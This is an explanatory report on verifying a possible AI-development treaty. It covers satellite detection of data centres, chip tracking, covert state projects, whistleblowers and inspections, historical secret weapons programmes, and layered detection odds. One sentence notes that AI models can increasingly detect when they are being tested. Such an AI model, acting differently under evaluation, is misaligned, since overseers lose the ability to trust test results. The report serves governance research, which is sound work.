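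Three features help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the electricity grid. Cooling equipment is also the main clue to a site's size. In *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that researchers often have little direct information about a site's power use, and that cooling helps them estimate it.

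The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate the power available to the computers, and from that the number of chips:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = computer power / power needed per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s.

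For a Google building in Omaha, the cooling model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. In the other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those values, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects its estimate of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the 100-megawatt site, that means a range of 49,000 to 96,000 H100s.

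Power estimates depend heavily on the type of cooling. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of its coverage had risen to 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The rest may not be hidden, since the researchers concentrate on large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. But even high coverage would not prove that the method can find hidden sites, because most of the listed sites belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits.

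### Checking what companies report

Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study followed a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and much of the steel was not in place until August.

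Images can also show whether a company is following its permits. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the available permits covered only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

Investigators can combine images with several other kinds of evidence, each of which leaves something uncertain.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
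|---|---|---|
| Visible-light images | Construction, cooling, generators and substations | Cannot show the chips or whether they are working |
| Thermal images | Heat from roofs, chillers and electrical equipment | Other industries produce heat too |
| Permits | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Plans change, and many places do not publish permits |
| Grid data | New connections and unusual electricity use | A site may generate its own power |

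Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is operating, which is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones for this. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal satellite images as a subject for future research, but expects the HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, to show useful detail at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Heat from roofs and chillers would not show whether the computers were training AI, running a bank's systems or storing videos.

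Grid records can correct estimates from images. In Memphis, the local utility reported that one new substation was supplying 142 megawatts and that xAI had requested another 150. A government could also look for customers whose electricity use had risen sharply without an obvious reason. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, suggests combining such data with procurement, customs, hiring and company records, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering. The proposal is only a sketch, but the approach makes sense because a project that stays out of one set of records may appear in another.

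### Small, shared and underground sites

Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of AI computing power. Even a site that satellite analysts consider small can be far above the draft treaty's registration limit. A 10-megawatt site would power about 6,900 H100s, whereas the largest cluster the treaty leaves unregistered has 16 H100s and uses about 20 kilowatts.

Smaller data centres are also harder to recognise because they can occupy part of an existing office block, factory or warehouse that may have had a substation and large cooling units for years. Some designs hide the usual features even at large sites. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. In hot countries, substations are often indoors.

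An underground data centre has no roof to photograph, and its owner may be able to place the cooling equipment some distance away. It still needs electricity and must release nearly all of that energy as heat, so investigators might notice power lines, vents or warm water. They might also have noticed the excavation during construction. These signs are much less specific to data centres than a row of chillers beside a new building, and a mine or military base could produce similar ones.

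Hiding a site also becomes easier as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. Each year, chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, so after three years the same computing capacity would need less than 1.5 megawatts.

### Following chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and looking for undeclared data centres, but would rely mainly on tracking chips. They think a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and distributed training could let several such clusters work on one model. About 500 data centres already exceeded 10 megawatts, and any of them might have enough power for a cluster of that size.

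They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data centre electricity went to uses other than AI, so inspectors who visited every data centre would spend most of their time on irrelevant ones. Some data centres would contain classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspections. After finding a building, inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside it.

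The narrow supply chain is the strongest argument for tracking chips. Inspectors could continuously watch the small number of plants that make them, whereas they cannot watch every building that might hold a data centre. They could also track the specialised lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines would probably prevent secret production for years.

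The smuggling figures only partly support their preference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 3% of the world's AI computing power had been smuggled into China, which would still be enough for many large training runs. Tracking would have to become much stricter to enforce a low limit, and it cannot recover old chips whose owners are unknown. Searching for undeclared data centres is therefore most useful for finding chips that have already gone missing.

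Searching for undeclared data centres is more likely to succeed if the owner keeps the chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart think such searches may work if inspectors are concerned only with sites of more than 50,000 chips. Fifty thousand missing H100s in one building would need about 73 megawatts, and investigators would have a reasonable chance of noticing the construction, cooling or power supply. If the owner divided them among ten existing buildings, each building would need only about 7 megawatts, and tracing who bought and shipped the chips would probably be easier than finding them from above.

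## How far a covert project could get and how it might be found

Some chips will escape any registry, and what can be done with them depends on who holds them. Scher, who studied how inspectors could enforce a ban on frontier AI research, considers three possible violators: a state with a secret project, an established developer, and a small group of independent researchers.

### Who might cheat

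| | State | Established developer | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hidden sites with diverted or smuggled chips | Its own declared clusters | A few servers |
| Experts | Has to recruit them quietly | Already employs them | A handful, perhaps unpaid |
| Algorithms | Published, stolen or developed in secret | Its own | Published, or a new idea |
| Data | Public, stolen or government data | Its own collections | Public data |
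| Money | State budget | Revenue that auditors can check | Savings, grants or donations |
| Has to hide from | Foreign intelligence agencies | Inspectors and its own staff | Police and cloud companies |
| Possible shortcut | Stealing a frontier model's weights | Training its existing models further | Downloading an open-weight model |

A state can guard its project with its own security services, and other governments may not know that the project exists. Recruitment is harder to hide. In a post on covert projects, MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and guesses that without the 500 most important researchers, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. A foreign intelligence agency could plausibly keep track of 500 people and notice if many of them moved to the same town or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy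 Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals.

Stolen weights would let a state skip much of the pre-training and could also make up for a lack of experts. Scher argues that most AI research still needs both people and chips, but a project with a model good enough to do the research would need only chips.

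An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, already has the chips, staff and data for a covert project. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let it keep selling its existing models, so it would have a legitimate reason to employ engineers and run large clusters. It would also keep the weights of its best models. But inspectors know where it is, and Scher describes such companies as generally law-abiding.

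A small group can run useful experiments on a few servers, starting from open weights and published methods or from another model's answers. It cannot easily test whether its ideas work in large models. If such groups progress at all, Scher expects them to do so slowly, with contributions from many people, or through an entirely new approach to AI.

A reader of MIRI's post suggested a richer private actor, a Latin American drug cartel that buys unwanted chips and hires researchers put out of work by a ban. MIRI replied that chips would still be valuable for legal uses, because the treaty allows people to run existing models, and that few researchers have the right skills. It expects social pressure and police work to keep most of them from joining a cartel, but concedes that the problem is "non-trivial".

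Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. It is also of little use for judging a state project, whose researchers would have their government's protection.

### How many chips a state could hide

A detailed attempt to estimate how far a covert project could get accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, and delay its arrival until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this arrangement, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

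The group also estimated how much AI computing power China could secretly obtain if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up post on open questions, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total (an 80% range) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

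In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the median for the covert project. The figures may differ because untraced chips need not all belong to one project.

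These are small shares of a very large total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power, including what it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The top of the AI Futures Project's range would therefore mean hiding as much computing power as the whole country had at the time of that estimate.

The range may still be too low, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips already smuggled into China provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power. A treaty with inspectors inside China might lose track of fewer chips.

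MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be unmonitored under its own, stricter treaty, but warns that nobody knows the real number. It expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips break, though it knows of no good estimate of how long they last. The table shows what each stock of chips could do in 30 days at 40% of rated speed.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 30 days |
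|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low guess | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| AI Futures Project, bottom of range | 200,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| MIRI, high guess, and one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| AI Futures Project, top of range | 2.8 million | 2.9 × 10^27 |

A project with even the smallest stock would take a month to reach the EU's threshold and three days to reach the draft treaty's limit on new training. With a stock of 500,000, a project could match Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4's training compute every month.

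### How computing power becomes progress

A covert project would still have far less computing power than everyone else. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

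If each further factor of 10 had the same effect, the relationship would be:

slowdown = (larger project's compute / smaller project's compute)^0.78

The exponent is 0.78 because 10^0.78 is about 6. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that amount, so it would progress about 60 times more slowly. It would need about five years to do what the larger effort could do in a month, or from a year and a half to ten years across the group's range. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would need a little over two years.

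The extrapolation is rough because the group's estimate covers only a tenfold difference, and these gaps are much wider. Scher also notes that researchers disagree about how much a lack of computing power limits AI research, and that the public evidence does not settle the question.

A covert project that progresses slowly compared with an unrestricted effort could still gain on companies that follow Plan A, because those companies deliberately hold back their research. The plan responds by letting lawful developers add computing power while restricting better algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms from published papers or leaks but can't copy a data centre.

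This choice matters because Plan A makes research public, so if lawful companies improved mainly through better methods, they would also be improving the covert project. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to know how to encourage methods that help only in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements depend on scale, which suggests that such methods exist, but nobody can choose in advance which kind researchers will discover.

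Weights and outputs can leak as well. The scenario assumes that the participating countries become confident they can prevent weight theft and resume scaling in January 2030. The plan could still work if that date slipped, but the countries would eventually have to agree on whether theft was still possible. A covert project that stole a new model every year would be much closer behind than you would expect from its chips. The group's open problems also include better limits on what a project could gain through distillation.

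### Whether a small project would be enough

Some critics think that comparing the two sides' computing power overlooks the danger that a small project might have enough to build something catastrophic. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post made this argument by assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. An H100 is rated at about that speed, so 1.5 million of them could in principle match the computation of more than a million brains.

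By this argument, hardware might not be the limit, but the project would still have to work out what to run on it. No one can yet reproduce a human mind on a computer, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. The same reader also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. A project could still do this under a ban on publication, but it would have to do the research itself, with fewer people and chips.

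A small project with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat all of DeepSeek-V3.2's training in about 12 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It could instead start from the best open weights and use all its compute for further training. The project would probably not overtake a well-equipped rival in general ability, but a state that wanted only a better tool for attacking computer networks might not need it to.

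The danger from a hidden project also depends on how much research others are doing. If 100 million H100-equivalents are doing lawful research, 500,000 hidden ones are a minor rival. If a treaty reduced the lawful stock to 10 million, the hidden stock would be a twentieth its size, and by the formula the hidden project would be about 10 times slower than lawful research instead of 60. After a complete halt, the hidden project might be the only one making progress.

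Tom Davidson calls Plan A's large legal stock of chips "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could quickly use it for the research the agreement had prohibited. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting computing power instead of algorithms would deal with this risk and be easier to enforce. However, any hidden chips would then make up a larger share of the world's research effort. Both positions seem reasonable, and the choice depends on whether a sudden collapse or long-term secret cheating is more likely.

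The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. Its numbers are best read as showing which assumptions matter. Two of these, the leakage of weights and the share of research that AI systems can do, could make a small project much more capable without any more chips.

### Getting people to talk

Finding a covert project depends heavily on people, because inspectors don't visit a hidden data centre and its operators don't report on it. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the most effective against secret projects.

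A whistleblower needs a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects informants' anonymity and pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A state running a secret AI project would not pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. For someone inside a dictatorship, asylum may matter more than money, and Scher suggests extending it to the whistleblower's family.

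More employees mean more possible whistleblowers. If each one independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^(number of employees)

If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a covert project, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with 20 employees and 87% with 200. But people's decisions are not independent. A government can pick loyal staff, isolate them, watch their families and tell most of them a cover story, such as that the chips are forecasting the weather, so that they don't know there is anything to report.

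Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments for chips and recruit sources among people close to researchers. They have experience looking for secret weapons programmes, but Scher thinks AI research is harder to find because its only conspicuous physical traces are chips and data centres. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed this kind of observation and prohibited each side from interfering with it. An AI treaty could copy this prohibition, which would at least make disguising a data centre a violation.

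Careless violators may also give themselves away in public. Researchers with ideological motives might post their results or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared work.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from the inspectors, but if the country is running the covert project, its representative should not be present. Private interviews, perhaps abroad, would be more useful but much harder to negotiate.

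Some of Plan A's designers hope that technology will make interviews more reliable. The AI Futures Project lists lie detectors among its "AI Silver Bullet" technologies, and wants developers to work on them openly so that no single government controls them. The evidence for lie detectors is poor so far. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for this.

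The newer methods look no better. In July 2026 a Pentagon official praised the use of AI to analyse deception and said developers had trained the models mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies, who have much less to lose than a spy. Scientists and lawyers objected that reading intentions from speech or faces has no scientific basis. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the responsible agency then said its current polygraph project did not analyse voices or facial expressions.

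Even a fairly good lie detector would raise many false alarms, as would a provider's detector for distillation. If 10 of 5,000 researchers work on a covert project, a test that catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 9 people from the project and 499 others. Scher argues that a weak signal can still justify a closer look, which is fair as long as nobody treats the signal as proof.

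Police could also run sting operations, offering researchers jobs on a fake secret project or asking chip owners to rent out chips without registering the rental. Stings would work better against private groups than against states, since a state would recruit from people it already controls.

### Watching known organisations

An established developer is easier to supervise because inspectors can work in its offices. The United States has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and MIRI proposes the same for companies that used to do frontier AI research. If OpenAI switched to only building products from existing models, American and Chinese auditors could check that its engineers were doing only that.

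A company with thousands of engineers produces far more code than a few auditors can read. Scher therefore suggests that AI systems scan the code and experiment records, and report only suspected violations so that commercial secrets stay private. The auditors would have to make sure the scan covered all the code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI systems.

Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was taking place. This would force a manager hiding a project to involve more people in the lie, some of whom might refuse or report it. The statements alone prove little, since a determined cheat would find people willing to sign.

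Monitoring declared clusters can help expose a project that runs mostly elsewhere, because someone who discovers a better training method on a few hidden chips may want to use it on a large monitored cluster. MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so that an unfamiliar method in the submitted code would be evidence of secret research. This check would miss a project that has enough hidden chips to avoid using a monitored cluster.

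A sudden improvement in a company's models could be another clue. If computing power and algorithms are both restricted, capabilities should stay roughly level. A model that does much better than its declared inputs can explain may have benefited from secret research, a stolen model or undeclared training. But Scher warns that nobody can predict capabilities precisely from those inputs, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so an unexpected score should only be a reason to investigate.

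Published weights may hold other clues, such as the kind of chip used to train them. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. Both kinds of evidence depend on access to a model, which a state could keep to itself.

### How long secret weapons programmes lasted

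Governments have hidden large weapons programmes from treaty partners before. The start dates below are approximate because programmes grow out of earlier research. Each end date is the year outsiders obtained convincing evidence of the main activity.

| Programme | Started | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
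| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group, then inspections |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence agencies |

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the material that Iraq had declared but had no practical way to search the buildings next door, where some of the secret work took place. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. A defector had described the enrichment equipment, and inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying it away while soldiers fired warning shots. They eventually identified more than 20 nuclear sites, whereas coalition planners had known of only two when the bombing began.

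The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The convention had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation credible. The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

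Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme. If 30,000 people had each independently had a 0.01% chance of exposing it in a year, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one of them did so in the first year. The programme lasted 16 years without any of its staff exposing it, which is a good reason to distrust the whistleblower formula when a police state controls the staff.

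The IAEA changed its methods after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand inspections at undeclared sites. When the agency demanded one in North Korea the next year, the government refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is voluntary, but countries that accept it must make much broader declarations and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect environmental samples.

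Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium in samples they took at a workshop in Tehran in 2003, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take any. Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003 until early 2006, about when it began or resumed building the plant at Fordow inside a mountain. Western agencies found the site before it was operating. The newer tools seem to have helped, although Fordow was one site in a country that several agencies were already watching closely.

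The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. Governments may be afraid of making a false accusation, revealing how they got their information, or receiving a similar demand in return. An AI treaty with the same clause might go unused for the same reasons.

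A covert AI project may be harder to find than a covert weapons programme in some ways and easier in others. Computation leaves no physical trace like uranium dust, and an owner can wipe a drive in minutes. The project could also be much smaller than Biopreparat, with fewer people who might reveal it. However, only a few factories make advanced chips, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can grow its own supplies. The greatest difference may be speed, since a weapons programme that stays hidden for three years may not have produced a weapon yet, while AI developers release much better models every few months.

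These cases also cannot show how long an average secret programme lasts, because nobody can list the ones that are still secret. Exposure was not always a complete surprise, because American officials had suspected the Soviet Union since at least 1979.

### Six layers of detection

Since each method can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining six of them, which they describe as largely independent.

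| Layer | Works at a declared data centre | Works at a hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Yes | Only if the chips still report or need a licence |
| Taps on network cables | Yes | No |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Only if inspectors know whom to ask |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | Yes |

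Suppose that each layer has a 20% chance of exposing a violation within two years. If all six work and their failures are independent, the combined chance at a declared site is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^6 = 74%

At a hidden site with no working chip security, only the three layers that depend on people remain, and the chance of detection falls to 49%. The technical layers still help indirectly, because good monitoring of declared chips forces a cheat to build a hidden site. Somebody may notice the cheat buying the chips, equipping the building or moving the staff.

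Time works in a similar way. If p is the monthly chance of discovery and n the number of months:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, they would find it within six months about 26% of the time and within two years about 71% of the time. Half of all projects would stay hidden for more than 13 months. In that time, 500,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, 70 times California's threshold, so even with this fairly good detection rate, inspectors could find a project too late.

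The 5% monthly chance of detection is only an illustration, and the historical record suggests a lower figure. The Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian programmes lasted an average of 14 years, which corresponds to about 0.6% a month. Fordow's three years correspond to about 3% a month.

The formula also assumes that each month brings a fresh chance, but one cause can defeat every method for years. A remote military site with carefully chosen staff may produce no whistleblowers, no useful interviews and no leaks to foreign agencies. If s is the probability that the project is hidden from every method in this way:

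chance of discovery = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

| Time | 5% a month | 5% a month, with a 30% chance of a shared failure | 0.6% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 19% | 4% |
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 years | 95% | 67% | 30% |

With a shared failure, waiting longer never raises the chance of detection above 70%. Adding a seventh method that relied on the same kind of source would not raise it much. An agreement would gain more from a method that fails for different reasons, such as counting chips at the factory to complement reports from people.

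### What proof would justify a response

Other governments would have to decide how to act on incomplete evidence. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips assumes a high standard of proof, because it counts the chips China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence. If the United States acted on weaker evidence, China could hide fewer chips, but the United States would wrongly accuse it more often.

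In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war with Iraq partly because their governments were confident that it still had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles. Part of the case came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose false story about mobile laboratories spread through several agencies' reports, so some of the apparent agreement between sources was repetition. This kind of shared failure can cause a false alarm as well as hide a real programme.

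As with provenance tests, serious consequences should require stronger evidence. An unusual score on a test or an unexplained gap in chip records would justify asking questions. A specific tip that fits independent evidence, such as power use at the named site, would justify an inspection. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This would guard against reckless accusations, but the judge would need to decide before anyone could empty the building.

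If a country refused an inspection, other countries would have to decide whether it was hiding a training run or an unrelated military secret. Inspectors could offer to look only at the chips and power supply. A second refusal would be much more suspicious and might justify sanctions, even without proof of a violation.

MIRI expects governments that believe superintelligence could kill everyone to threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure if it refuses monitoring, an approach the institute calls "verification at gunpoint". The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a similar threat as part of "mutually assured compute destruction". Such threats might deter cheating. But if one nuclear power attacked another because of a mistaken estimate, it could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was supposed to prevent, so an attack would require physical evidence that several governments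 had examined for themselves.

Outsiders would not know how far a hidden project had got. MIRI discusses running a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as a covert one might have, to show the authorities what to expect. The institute is undecided because a shadow project would do some of the dangerous research that the treaty bans. Its researchers would also have to guess which methods the covert project was using.

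In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI, but had no agreement to limit training or admit each other's inspectors. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators made no concrete commitments. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, China was also working on a global organisation for AI cooperation, and its top diplomat said it was speeding up that work. The same article compares Plan A's politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside their own interests. MIRI thinks leaders would find the political will for its treaty, which is now lacking, if they came to share even part of its fear of superintelligence.
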